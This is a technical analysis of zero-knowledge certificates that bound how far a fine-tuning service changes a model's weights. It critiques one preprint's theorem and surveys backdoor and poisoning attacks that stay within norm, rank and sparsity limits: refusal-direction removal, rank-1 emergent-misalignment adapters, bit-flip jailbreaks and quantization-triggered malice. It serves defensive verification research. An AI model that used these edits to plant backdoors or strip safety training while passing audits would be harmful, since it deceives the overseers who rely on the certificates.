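|---|---|---|---|---|
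| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 512 tokens | 42 s | 19.9 MiB | 0.42 s |
| Solberg's *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The *zkLLMPoT* time adds up separate benchmarks of the main operations and leaves out 206 seconds for committing to the weights. For models with 13 billion weights, the same method gives a proving time of 131 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) produces much shorter proofs, at 3.2 to 3.7 KB for each attention or feedforward part. However, its full-block measurements stop at a width of 128, far below that of any current language model.

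Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, which proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 MB per request. In the first version of their preprint, Shang and Chen still called models with 70 to 500 billion weights an engineering challenge for their prover.

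Committing to the fine-tuned weights could be the slowest step in making a closeness certificate. At *zkLLMPoT*'s rate, it would take 14 to 17 minutes for seven billion weights, longer than the 8.2 minutes Shang and Chen reported for their entire proof on the same type of processor. Their figure is possible if the service used KZG only for the attention matrices, which hold about two billion weights in such a model, and put the other weights in hash trees. But then it couldn't have made real norm proofs for the weights in the hash trees.

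Encoded hash trees are much faster. For a 16,384-token sequence, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion numbers and completes the whole proof in 398 seconds, which is about 1.5 billion numbers per second. At that rate, seven billion weights and a marking vector of the same length would take around ten seconds.

Two obstacles remain before a service with secret weights could use such a prover. *Sable* lacks the masking that would hide the weights, although FlashProve suggests that masking is feasible at this scale. *Sable*'s 31-bit prime is also so small that squaring a single 16-bit drift entry can cause wraparound, so a norm proof would have to split the numbers into smaller pieces and keep track of the carries.

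A service can also replace a large proof with a smaller one showing that the large proof passes the check. *ZKProphet* notes that wrapping other systems' proofs this way with Groth16 gives short proofs and constant checking time. For *Sable*, this requires proving about 4.2 million hash computations. Solberg has built the circuit for one hash computation and puts its constraint proof at 2.8 microseconds, or about 12 seconds for all of them, but has not finished the rest.

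### Do short proofs need structured updates?

Shang and colleagues claim that a succinct proof is possible only because norm, rank and sparsity bounds give the drift structure. They support this with a theorem that proofs about unstructured drift must be about as long as the model. The theorem concerns statistical soundness, meaning that even a prover with unlimited computing power can't cheat.

Shang and colleagues base their argument on a communication problem. Alice holds one string of n bits and Bob holds another. They know that the strings differ either in at most t positions or in at least 3t. Alice sends Bob one message, and he has to decide which is the case. Shang and colleagues treat the two strings as the base and fine-tuned weights. They argue that if a short proof could show that at most t weights had changed, Alice could send it as her message. They then cite a result that any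 such message must have a length proportional to n.

The argument fails because Alice, the sender, can't make the proof. She holds only W0, and the prover needs both W0 and W*. If she had both, she could count the differences herself and send Bob a single bit. The first version has the same gap with the roles reversed, since Bob computes the proof from both strings although he holds only one.

The theorem is also false as stated in the first version. The definition gives the verifier both sets of weights, so the verifier can count the changes without a proof. An empty proof, which has length zero, therefore satisfies every requirement in the definition.

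Even the communication problem can be solved with a short message. Suppose t is 10% of n, so the strings differ in either at most 10% or at least 30% of their positions. Alice picks 100 random positions and sends them to Bob with her bits at those positions. Bob counts the mismatches and answers "far" if there are 20 or more. He is wrong at most about 1% of the time. When n is 16.8 million, the message takes 2,500 bits, and doubling n adds only 100 bits.

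The linear bound in the literature concerns a much narrower gap, between distances of n/2 − √n and n/2 + √n, so it does not apply to distances of t and 3t. For 16.8 million positions, Bob would have to distinguish 8,384,512 differences from 8,392,704. The number of samples he needs grows with the inverse square of the relative gap, so he would need about as many samples as there are positions.

The theorem's "unstructured" drifts are all those with at most t changed entries, which are exactly the drifts that a sparsity bound of k = t allows.

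A proof that a model obeys a norm, rank or sparsity policy can't be statistically sound if the commitment is short. There are far more possible sets of weights than 32-byte commitments, so many sets must share one. A service with unlimited computing power could commit to a model that breaks the policy, then find one that obeys it and has the same commitment.

Short proofs are possible if the service is assumed to have only realistic computing power. Cryptographers call a proof system an argument if its soundness depends on this assumption. Groth16 is an argument, and *zkSAS* (2026) describes checking one of its proofs as taking a constant number of pairings plus a small amount of work for each public input. The insurer should therefore supply commitments as public inputs, because if it supplied billions of base weights, its work would again grow linearly with the number of weights.

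Within these limits, a service can give a short proof for any policy that a program can check efficiently, structured or not. Shang and Chen acknowledge in the first version that their theorem doesn't rule out succinct arguments for arbitrary kinds of drift. Structure can still save the prover a lot of work, for example when a service commits to a separate adapter instead of the merged weights.

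## Setting the bounds for a whole model

A proof about one matrix doesn't limit what the service did to the rest of the model, so the insurer's policy has to cover every block, including the embedding table and the small bias and normalisation vectors.

Shang and Chen give an example policy for transformers. It sets a rank bound on every attention matrix, to match LoRA adapters, and a norm bound on the feedforward matrices and normalisation vectors, whose updates they expect to be small. The embedding table gets a sparsity bound. The model passes only if every block passes.

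This policy bounds only one measure for each block and leaves the other two unbounded, so a service could set a few embedding entries to a million. A safer policy bounds more than one measure on the same block, for example a rank of at most 8 and a norm of at most 3.

Applying a rank bound to smaller blocks loosens it unless the insurer also lowers the limit. Shang and Chen suggest that a verifier could apply the bound to each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. In GPT-2, each 768 by 768 attention matrix splits into 12 heads of width 64. If each head's drift may have rank up to 8, the whole matrix's drift may have rank up to 96.

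### The GPT-2 run

Shang and Chen tested such a policy on a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 124 million weights, after a LoRA update of rank 8. They allowed rank 8 in each of the 48 attention matrices, a norm of 3.0 in each of the 24 feedforward matrices, and 200 changed entries in the embedding table. The proofs for these 73 blocks took 6.2 minutes to generate and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and totaled 1.7 MB. When they lowered the rank bound to 4, the verifier correctly rejected the model.

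The totals are sums of the prototype's block figures, so the 10.5 milliseconds leave out the same cryptographic work as those figures do. The 24 norm proofs account for about nine-tenths of both the size and the checking time.

The 73 blocks also don't cover the whole model. They consist of 48 attention matrices, 24 feedforward matrices and one table. That leaves out the biases, the table of position vectors and the normalisation vectors, even though the policy names the normalisation vectors. Together, the missing blocks hold about 908,000 weights, or 0.7% of the model.

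Changing weights that the proofs don't cover can ruin the model. Just before GPT-2 computes the probability of each possible next word, its final normalisation multiplies 768 numbers by learned scales and adds learned offsets. If a service set all 768 scales to zero, the model would give the same probabilities whatever the user typed, and all 73 proofs would still pass. The insurer should check that the certified blocks together include every weight in the model.

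Including an unchanged block in the certificate takes almost no extra work. With Pedersen-style commitments, if the drift is zero, dividing the commitment to the fine-tuned block by the commitment to the base block leaves only the random part. The service can reveal that one random number, and the insurer can check it without learning any weights.

The GPT-2 run would have failed such a check. Under LoRA, layers without an adapter should have zero drift, but Shang and Chen report drift norms of 0.3 to 2.9 in them, without explaining why. Perhaps their training also updated those layers directly, in which case the update was not purely LoRA. The feedforward bound of 3.0 is just above this range, so the policy accepted drift that a bound of zero would have exposed.

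### Small allowances across many blocks

The total norm is the square root of the sum of the squared block norms. If 24 blocks each have a norm of 3.0, the total is 3 × √24, or about 14.7. A larger model with 224 matrices could reach about 45 under the same limit per matrix.

Changes to different layers can also reinforce each other. Suppose a toy network has 24 layers that each multiply a number by 1, and the policy lets each layer's weight move by 0.1. If the service raises all 24 weights to 1.1, an input of 1 produces an output of about 9.8. If the policy also limits the norm of the whole drift to 0.1, the service can raise all 24 weights by only about 0.02 each, and the output is about 1.6.

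The insurer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each block. A limit on the total alone would let the service put all of the allowed change into one matrix. With exact norm proofs, the service only has to add one range proof for the total, because it has already committed to each block's squared norm and anyone can multiply those commitments to get a commitment to the sum.

### Small allowances over many updates

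Suppose the service updates the insurer's model every month and proves each time that the new version is close to the previous month's. Each certificate is correct, but it limits only that month's change, so the total change from the original base can be much larger. After ten updates of rank 8, the total change may have rank 80. Ten updates of norm 3.0 add up to a norm of 30 if they point the same way, or about 9.5 if they are perpendicular. Ten updates that each change 200 entries may change 2,000 in total.

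The insurer should therefore have each version checked against the original base too. This also keeps an early alteration detectable in later versions. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit for a weight edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit missed two edited models when they were compared with references that had already been edited the same way.

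The monthly check is still useful because it limits how far the new version has moved from the one the insurer last tested. But the two checks may need different limits. A service might take the safer approach of discarding the old adapter each month and training a new rank-4 adapter from the original base. Each version then differs from the base by rank 4, but two successive versions can differ by rank 8, so a monthly limit of 4 would reject the service.

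The original base can be hard to identify in a chain of releases. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the first fine-tuned stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00. The closest match, at 0.995, was a checkpoint that the developers had published only as a side branch. Any reasonable policy that took the main release as the base would have rejected a legitimately fine-tuned model.

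### What honest updates look like

Norm, rank and sparsity bounds are useful only if honest updates can meet them, and this depends on the training method.

LoRA fixes the rank of the update in advance, unless the service merges the adapter into the weights and rounds the result. In Shang and Chen's GPT-2 run, the update had an effective rank of 8, the same as its adapter. They give no norms for the adapted matrices, so the run doesn't help an insurer choose a norm bound for them.

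Full fine-tuning, which can update every weight, produces changes of high rank. According to Altaf, Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that capturing 90% of such an update's squared norm took a rank 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks. They also thought that the singular values of a fine-tuned matrix looked much like those of the base matrix with random noise added.

Altaf returned to this question with two small language models, one of them Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training it on example instructions and answers, he counted the singular values of each matrix's drift that were at least 1% of the largest. The count averaged 97% of the maximum possible, compared with 99.6% for random matrices. The drift was close to noise by this measure, but its strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. Honest drift therefore has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

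The tail is too large to ignore, since capturing 90% of the squared norm took 54% of the available directions. A policy that allowed low-rank drift plus a small remainder would still reject the update, because most of it would fall in the remainder. Honest updates from full fine-tuning already have nearly full rank, so Shang and Chen's argument that honest updates have low effective rank and backdoors raise it doesn't hold there.

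**Reinforcement learning**, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, at first seemed to suit sparsity bounds. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models from before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after training on example answers. Their definition of reinforcement learning includes methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

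Even so, in an eight-billion-weight model trained with DPO, about 1.5 billion weights changed, or 18.6% of the total. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models whose ranks Mukherjee and colleagues report, the average rank of the drift was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A policy couldn't list in advance which weights would change, because two runs with different random seeds shared only about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

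### Sparse only at 16 bits

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two 16-bit weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance is too loose for small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still be treated as unchanged, even though it would count as a change in a sparsity certificate.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with a tolerance that is smaller for smaller weights, which for BF16 amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. In the models it tested, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for training on example answers.

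Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Training software often keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and converts it to BF16 for use, and a small change to the master copy may disappear in the conversion. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measures both copies of a 30-billion-weight model in five reinforcement-learning setups. In all five, the sparsity appeared during the conversion, not in the 32-bit update. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that updates to 32-bit master weights can change every entry.

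Altaf's experiments show how much the format matters. In an early round, he stored the weights in BF16 during training, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. When he switched to 32 bits, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same, even in the DPO runs.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity, since the software they studied also accumulates changes at 32 bits. In their view, reinforcement learning repeatedly makes very small updates to the same weights, which BF16 storage then hides. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the sparsity disappeared.

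Longer training also makes the weight update less sparse. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4% of a model's BF16 weights stayed the same at each step. But small changes accumulate in the 32-bit copy of the weights until they are large enough to change the BF16 weights. A sparsity limit based on one step would therefore reject an honestly trained model after many steps.

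The same training run can therefore pass or fail depending on which copy the service commits to. The insurer's policy should name the number format, and the service should commit to the copy it runs.

### Which honest updates fail

The table shows which honest updates each kind of bound would reject. The norms are for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Altaf reports them for 168 matrices combined, so the per-matrix figures assume that the drift is spread evenly.

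| Honest update | Norm per matrix | Rank | Changed weights | Bounds that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | varies with training | at most the adapter's rank | nearly all in adapted matrices | sparsity |
| Full fine-tuning on example answers, 32 bits | about 0.8 | nearly full | nearly all | rank, sparsity |
| DPO, 32 bits | about 0.1 | nearly full | nearly all | rank, sparsity |
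| Reinforcement learning, released in BF16 | usually not reported | nearly full | 8% to 64% | rank, any small sparsity limit |

A rank bound therefore suits only adapters whose updates are not rounded, and a tight sparsity bound suits none of these methods. A norm bound can work for all of them, but the right value varies widely. Among the released models that Altaf measured, the DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 changed the weights by less than 0.5% of their norm. Full post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changed them by 1% to 13%. In models specialised in code or mathematics, the norm of the change was about as large as that of the weights.

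An honest service can also fail a norm bound simply because it trained for longer than the insurer expected. Altaf's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B show how the norm depends on the data and the number of training steps:

| Training | Steps | Total norm | Repeat with another seed and data sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example instructions and answers | 1,840 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Wikipedia text | 1,910 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
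| Python code | 680 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer run | 1,820 | 10.1 | not repeated |
| DPO, starting from the first model | 570 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

### Choosing the numbers

In the first version of their preprint, Shang and Chen recommend setting the norm bound at two to three times the norm observed in fine-tuning, and the rank bound at twice the rank used in training.

The advice on norms is too generous if the insurer can run a trial of the planned training. Altaf's repeats differed by about 1%, so a margin of 20% would probably be enough, although he repeated each run only once and used small models. If the trial differs from the real job, even a factor of three may be too little. For example, a bound based on the DPO run would be at most 4.1 and would reject every other run in the table. The contract should therefore fix the method, the amount of data and the number of steps before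 anyone sets the bound.

A wide margin also lets a dishonest service hide a large change. Suppose the honest update has a norm of 1 and the bound is 3. The service can make the honest update and add a perpendicular change with a norm of √(9 − 1), or about 2.8, which is nearly three times the norm of the update the insurer ordered. With a bound of 1.2, the perpendicular change can have a norm of at most √(1.44 − 1), or about 0.66. Enforcing such a tight bound requires an exact norm proof or many random projections.

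Setting the limit at twice the adapter's rank is a mistake whether the adapter is kept separate or merged. A separate adapter of rank 8 never exceeds rank 8, so a limit of 16 only leaves the service eight spare directions for its own changes. A merged and rounded adapter would probably fail at 16 as well. Shang and Chen set the limit at the adapter's own rank in the GPT-2 run, which is the better rule.

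Norm and rank bounds, however well chosen, can't separate a good update from a harmful one with the same norm and rank. Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into an assistant and replaced its directions with random ones, while keeping every matrix's singular values. This left the norm and rank of the update to each matrix unchanged, so any bounds on those two measures would accept both updates or reject both. The base model solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. The real update raised that score to 64.5%, while the random one lowered it to 5.8%.

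## Poisoning that stays within the bounds

A limit on the size of an update can't distinguish good updates from harmful ones of the same size. The limit would still be useful if every update within it were nearly harmless, which depends on how much a small change in the weights can change the model's behaviour.

### How far the output can move

Shang and colleagues bound how much a change in the weights can change the output. If the output is a Lipschitz function of the weights with constant L, a weight drift of norm ε changes the output by at most Lε. They add that this bound can be conservative.

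For a neural network, such a constant exists only if the inputs have bounded length and the weights stay in a bounded region. A single layer turns an input x into Wx, so a drift Δ in W changes the output by Δx, and doubling the input doubles the change. In a deeper network, the effect of moving one weight also depends on the others. If an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights in turn, moving the first by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 when the second is 1, but by 1 when the second is 100.

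The constant can be very large. In a network of 24 linear layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, each layer can at most double the length of its input. If fine-tuning changes every layer by a matrix of spectral norm 0.01, the effect of each change can be multiplied by the other 23 layers by up to 2²³, or about 8.4 million. Together, the 24 changes can move the output by about 24 × 0.01 × 8.4 million, or 2 million times the length of the input. The exact limit is 2.01²⁴ − 2²⁴, about 2.1 million.

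A network reaches this limit if every layer doubles its input and every change adds 0.01 to that factor along the same direction. The original output is 16.8 million times as long as the input, so the change is only 13% of it. The relative change can be much larger for other inputs. Suppose each layer works on two numbers, doubling the first and leaving the second alone, so the input (0, 1) comes out unchanged. If the service raises one weight in the first layer from 0 to 0.01, that layer adds a hundredth of the second number to the first. The other 23 layers each double the first number, and the output is about (83,886, 1).

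This drift has a norm of 0.01, a rank of 1 and one changed entry, so it would pass almost any policy that permits changes to the first layer. Real transformers rescale their internal vectors between layers, which stops the numbers from growing like this. But rescaling (83,886, 1) to length 1 gives a vector that points almost exactly along the first axis, when it should point along the second.

The insurer could try to work backwards from the behaviour it wants to protect to a limit on drift. Suppose the 24-layer network's outputs include scores for denying and approving a claim, and the denial score leads by 3 on some input of length 1. The Lipschitz bound guarantees that the decision stands only if the norm of the whole drift is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest change that BF16 can store in a weight of 2 is 0.0078, so any change to such a weight would exceed that limit.

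### Certified regions around a model

Researchers have looked for tighter guarantees than this. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes an early attempt by Weng and colleagues (2020), who compute regions around a network's weights within which its prediction is guaranteed not to change. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how far a norm-limited weight change can reduce the margin, the lead of one class's score over another's. The paper covers changes to one layer, all layers or a chosen set, and uses the bounds to train networks that tolerate such changes better.

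These guarantees are sound but cover only small weight changes. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* calls the 2021 bounds pessimistic and instead characterises the smallest weight change that could alter a prediction. Its formula works for any architecture but depends on a Lipschitz constant for the weights.

A more basic difficulty is that a certified margin holds for only one input. The insurer can compute a region for each claim in its test set, but a backdoor acts on inputs that contain a trigger the insurer doesn't know. To rule out a backdoor, the insurer would need a region that holds for every text a customer might send.

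For a single linear layer, the smallest harmful change is easy to find exactly. Suppose the layer receives a vector x and one score leads another by m. The smallest drift that closes the gap has norm

m / (√2 ‖x‖).

The smallest such change is the product of a column, which raises one score and lowers the other, and a row, which is a multiple of x, so it also has rank 1.

In a model of width 4,096, normalisation typically gives the final vector a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096, before any learned scaling. A drift of norm 0.033 in the last matrix can then erase a lead of 3. A norm bound of 3.0, the value the GPT-2 policy used for feedforward matrices, would allow the service to shift the gap by about 270.

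The same change shifts the scores of other inputs in proportion to their overlap with x, so the scores of inputs perpendicular to x do not change. A backdoor can exploit this if its trigger pushes the vector in a direction that is rare in ordinary text.

### Harm from a single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write in that direction, the models answered requests they had previously refused, and their other abilities hardly suffered.

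The edit subtracts a column times a row from each matrix, so every block's drift has rank 1. The drift is also small. If a matrix writes about equally in 4,096 directions, each direction holds 1/4,096 of its squared norm, so removing one changes the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6%. The edit would probably pass a norm bound set for the full post-training that Altaf measured but fail one set for the much smaller DPO and reinforcement-learning updates of OLMo 2.

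Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. They also produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights. Their improved models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so the insurer couldn't expect to recognise such a model by garbled text.

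The lowest rank limit that permits any change is 1, so no rank bound short of freezing the matrix would exclude either of these changes. Low rank also does not distinguish a poisoned LoRA adapter from a clean one, because all LoRA adapters have low rank by construction, including the backdoored ones that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues study.

### Harm from a few weights

Sparse attacks come partly from research on hardware faults, in which an attacker flips bits in a running machine's memory. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by flipping one bit of one weight. The trigger worked up to 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. For language models, *PrisonBreak* (2024), by Coalson and colleagues, reports that flipping at most 25 bits made models with billions of weights comply with harmful requests.

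A fine-tuning service has an easier job than these attackers because it can write anything into the file. The GPT-2 policy allowed 200 changed entries in the embedding table alone. If the insurer applied a similar allowance to other blocks, 25 changed weights would use about an eighth of it.

Whether a norm bound catches a bit flip depends on which bit it is. BF16 numbers and 32-bit floats each have eight exponent bits, and flipping one of them multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or a much larger factor. With a bound of 3.0, a flip that multiplies a weight of 0.02 by 16 passes because the drift is 0.30, but one that multiplies it by 256 fails because the drift is 5.1.

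Counting changed rows in the embedding table suits honest vocabulary updates better than counting changed entries, but it allows a different attack. The model looks up a token's row only when that token occurs in the text, so a service can change a rare token's row without affecting how the model reads text that lacks the token. (GPT-2 also uses this table to choose its next word, so the change would alter how often it produces that token.) If the service gives the rare token another word's vector, the model reads the token as that word. This changes one row and has rank 1, just like an honest update to one product name.

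### Small movements in every weight

Keeping the norm of the weight change small doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg and colleagues limited how far each weight could move from its original value and searched within that limit for a backdoor that left the model's ordinary predictions intact. They found such backdoors in several vision and language tasks, with a very small average relative change in the weights.

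Their limit applied to each weight separately, so it doesn't convert directly into a Frobenius norm. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has a drift norm of 3.0 if every weight moves by about 0.0007. For weights of typical size 0.02, that is a change of about 4%, and the service can choose whether each of the 16.8 million weights moves up or down.

More recent attacks on language models exploit rounding. Egashira and colleagues, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) and *Mind the Gap* (2025), built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after a user compresses them to fewer bits per weight. The two versions differ only by rounding errors. If an insurer certifies a full-precision file and then compresses it, the certificate does not cover the weights the insurer runs.

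The four kinds of change compare as follows:

| Harmful change | Norm | Rank | Changed weights | Bounds that could reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | about 1.6% of each edited matrix | 1 | nearly all in edited matrices | sparsity, tight norm |
| One rank-1 adapter | depends on training | 1 | nearly all in one matrix | sparsity, perhaps norm |
| At most 25 flipped bits | depends on the bits | at most 25 | at most 25 | norm or rank in some cases |
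| Small movement of every weight | small | not restricted | nearly all | rank, sparsity |

A policy with tight limits on all three measures would reject most of these changes. It would also reject honest work, because no common training method fits a tight sparsity limit. For an adapter job, the insurer can realistically combine a rank bound with a norm bound. The first two changes in the table have the lowest possible rank, so only the norm bound could stop them.

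### The case that poisoning needs larger changes

These results conflict with the assumption, in the first version of Shang and colleagues' preprint, that backdoors and the removal of safety training typically require coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular weights. Their hope of hindering attackers depends on that assumption.

The claim about coordination is sometimes right, since removing the refusal direction involves a matching edit in every layer. But their policies limit each block separately, so matching rank-1 edits pass as easily as unrelated ones. And the rank-1 adapter that Turner and colleagues trained needed no coordination between layers.

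The works the preprint cites don't establish the claim either. For backdoors, it cites *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), in which Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They measured how often a trigger phrase made the model classify a negative review as positive. In one experiment, they added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive training reviews, 5% of that class, and kept their correct labels. The phrase then worked on 99.2% of negative test reviews from the same source, compared with 9.9% without poisoning.

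When they also changed the labels, 20 poisoned examples (0.2% of the data) were enough for a 100% success rate on all four review datasets they tested.

These experiments vary the trigger's position and wording and the share of poisoned data. They measure success rates and accuracy, not the norm, rank or sparsity of the update. If anything, they make a large structural difference between clean and poisoned updates seem unlikely. When the two training sets share all but 20 examples and the service follows the same training procedure, the updates will probably have similar norms. The service could even prove that it followed that procedure, since the poison is in the data and not in the procedure.

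The preprint cites *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) on the removal of safety training. That paper analyses how safety training changes a model's weights and internal activity in a synthetic setting, and how jailbreaks and adversarial inputs get past it. Those attacks change only the input, not the weights, so they don't show how large a weight edit an attacker would need.

Removing safety training never requires a larger change to the weights than the training caused, because subtracting the drift from that training undoes it. This reversal has the same norm, rank and number of changed weights as the drift. Developers of open models sometimes publish the weights from before and after each training stage, so a service may be able to compute the drift by subtraction.

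The third citation, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), tests whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor already in a model. In a LLaMA model with a fixed sentence as the trigger, the backdoor still worked almost every time after training with LoRA or learned prompts, but 14% of the time after full fine-tuning. The gap was smaller in some other cases. In BERT, an older language model, with a rare word as the trigger, the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time after LoRA and 77.6% of the time after full fine-tuning.

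Zhao and colleagues don't address how large a change must be to plant a backdoor. Their result does show a drawback of tight bounds, though, because the small updates that a strict policy permits are also the least likely to remove a fault from the base model. Raghuram and colleagues found that even a full run of further training can fail to remove a backdoor. After they trained a poisoned model on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews, the trigger still worked on 86% of negative reviews from the original source, but on only 11% to 13% of those from the three other collections.

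### Does weight distance predict behaviour?

A norm bound might still be a useful rough guide if larger weight changes usually led to larger changes in behaviour. The best evidence on this comes from research into forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets.

Their controlled experiment used a small network that had learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They fine-tuned it further on the digits alone, using different training methods and settings, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They then fitted a curve relating the loss to each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

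| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Total variation between outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over the possible answers, and it is zero when they agree. In this experiment it predicted forgetting far better than any of the weight distances tested. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes that caused no forgetting and small ones that did. They didn't test the Frobenius norm, but they did test the spectral norm and an importance-weighted distance, which are closely related to it.

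Rank and sparsity had no predictive value. Every training method produced full-rank drift, and the sparsity was again an effect of BF16 rounding. Models trained at 32 bits performed identically without the sparsity.

KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in larger models. In the original experiments on language models, the curve's R² fell to 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities across several models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. The paper also found that a larger divergence doesn't necessarily go with more forgetting.

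None of these experiments had an adversary. Forgetting is accidental and spread over many inputs, while a backdoor deliberately changes the model's behavior on a few. An insurer that replaced its norm bound with a limit on average KL divergence could therefore miss the backdoor. Suppose a trigger raises the chance of approving a bad claim from 1% to 99%, which gives a KL divergence of about 4.5 on that claim. If one claim in 100,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor adds only 0.000045 to the average, and it adds nothing if no test claim contains the trigger.

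### What the bounds do exclude

The bounds are most useful against crude substitution. Limiting the change in weights to 20% of the base weights' norm would accept all the full post-training that Altaf measured and reject an unrelated model, whose weights would differ from the base by far more. This works only for fine-tuning that changes the weights modestly, because a limit loose enough to accept his code and mathematics models would exclude much less.

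A tight policy also limits how much new material a service can hide. Recording 200 changes to GPT-2's embedding table takes about 25 bits for each position and 16 for each new value, or roughly a kilobyte in all. A rank-4 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 64 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and adapters on all 128 attention matrices of a 32-layer model would take 8 megabytes. A service couldn't store a second language model in 8 megabytes, but a trigger phrase and the answer it should produce would fit in far less than a kilobyte.

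The norm limits the number of separate triggers as well, at least in a single linear layer. If the service wants several perpendicular inputs each to overcome a lead of m, the squared norms of the necessary changes add up. A bound of ε therefore allows at most

2ε²‖x‖² / m²

triggers. With a vector length of 64 and a lead of 3, a bound of 0.1 allows nine of them. A rank bound doesn't reduce this number if all the triggers lead to the same answer, because the combined change still has rank 1.

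Honest training needs a looser bound than that. Full fine-tuning on example answers moved each matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B by about 0.8, and a bound of 0.8 on this layer would allow more than 500 triggers. The calculation also assumes the service edits only the last layer. The rest of the network can amplify a smaller change made in an earlier layer.

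## Telling poisoned adapters from clean ones by their weights

A norm bound that allows hundreds of triggers could still be useful if poisoned updates were usually larger than clean ones, because the insurer could set its limit between the two. Researchers have tested this mainly on LoRA adapters, which people share in large numbers on sites such as Hugging Face. They train some adapters on clean data and others on poisoned data, then look for a measurement of the weights that separates the two groups.

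A common way to rate such a measurement is the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means every poisoned adapter scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Clean and poisoned adapters of the same type don't differ in maximum rank or sparsity, so a detector has to rely on the norm or on finer properties of the drift that none of the three bounds restricts.

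### Size and shape

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied rank-16 adapters that change the four attention matrices in one layer of a model. A poisoned adapter might answer "HACKED" whenever the input contains the rare token "cf". For each matrix, they compute five statistics of the drift:

- its Frobenius norm
- its largest singular value
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values
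- its spectral entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar in size
- the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A logistic regression multiplies each of these 20 numbers by a learned weight and combines the results into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. It classified every test adapter correctly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

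The norm contributed little to detecting poisoned adapters. On its own it reached an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61, while the kurtosis and the measures of spectral shape reached 0.75 to 0.98.

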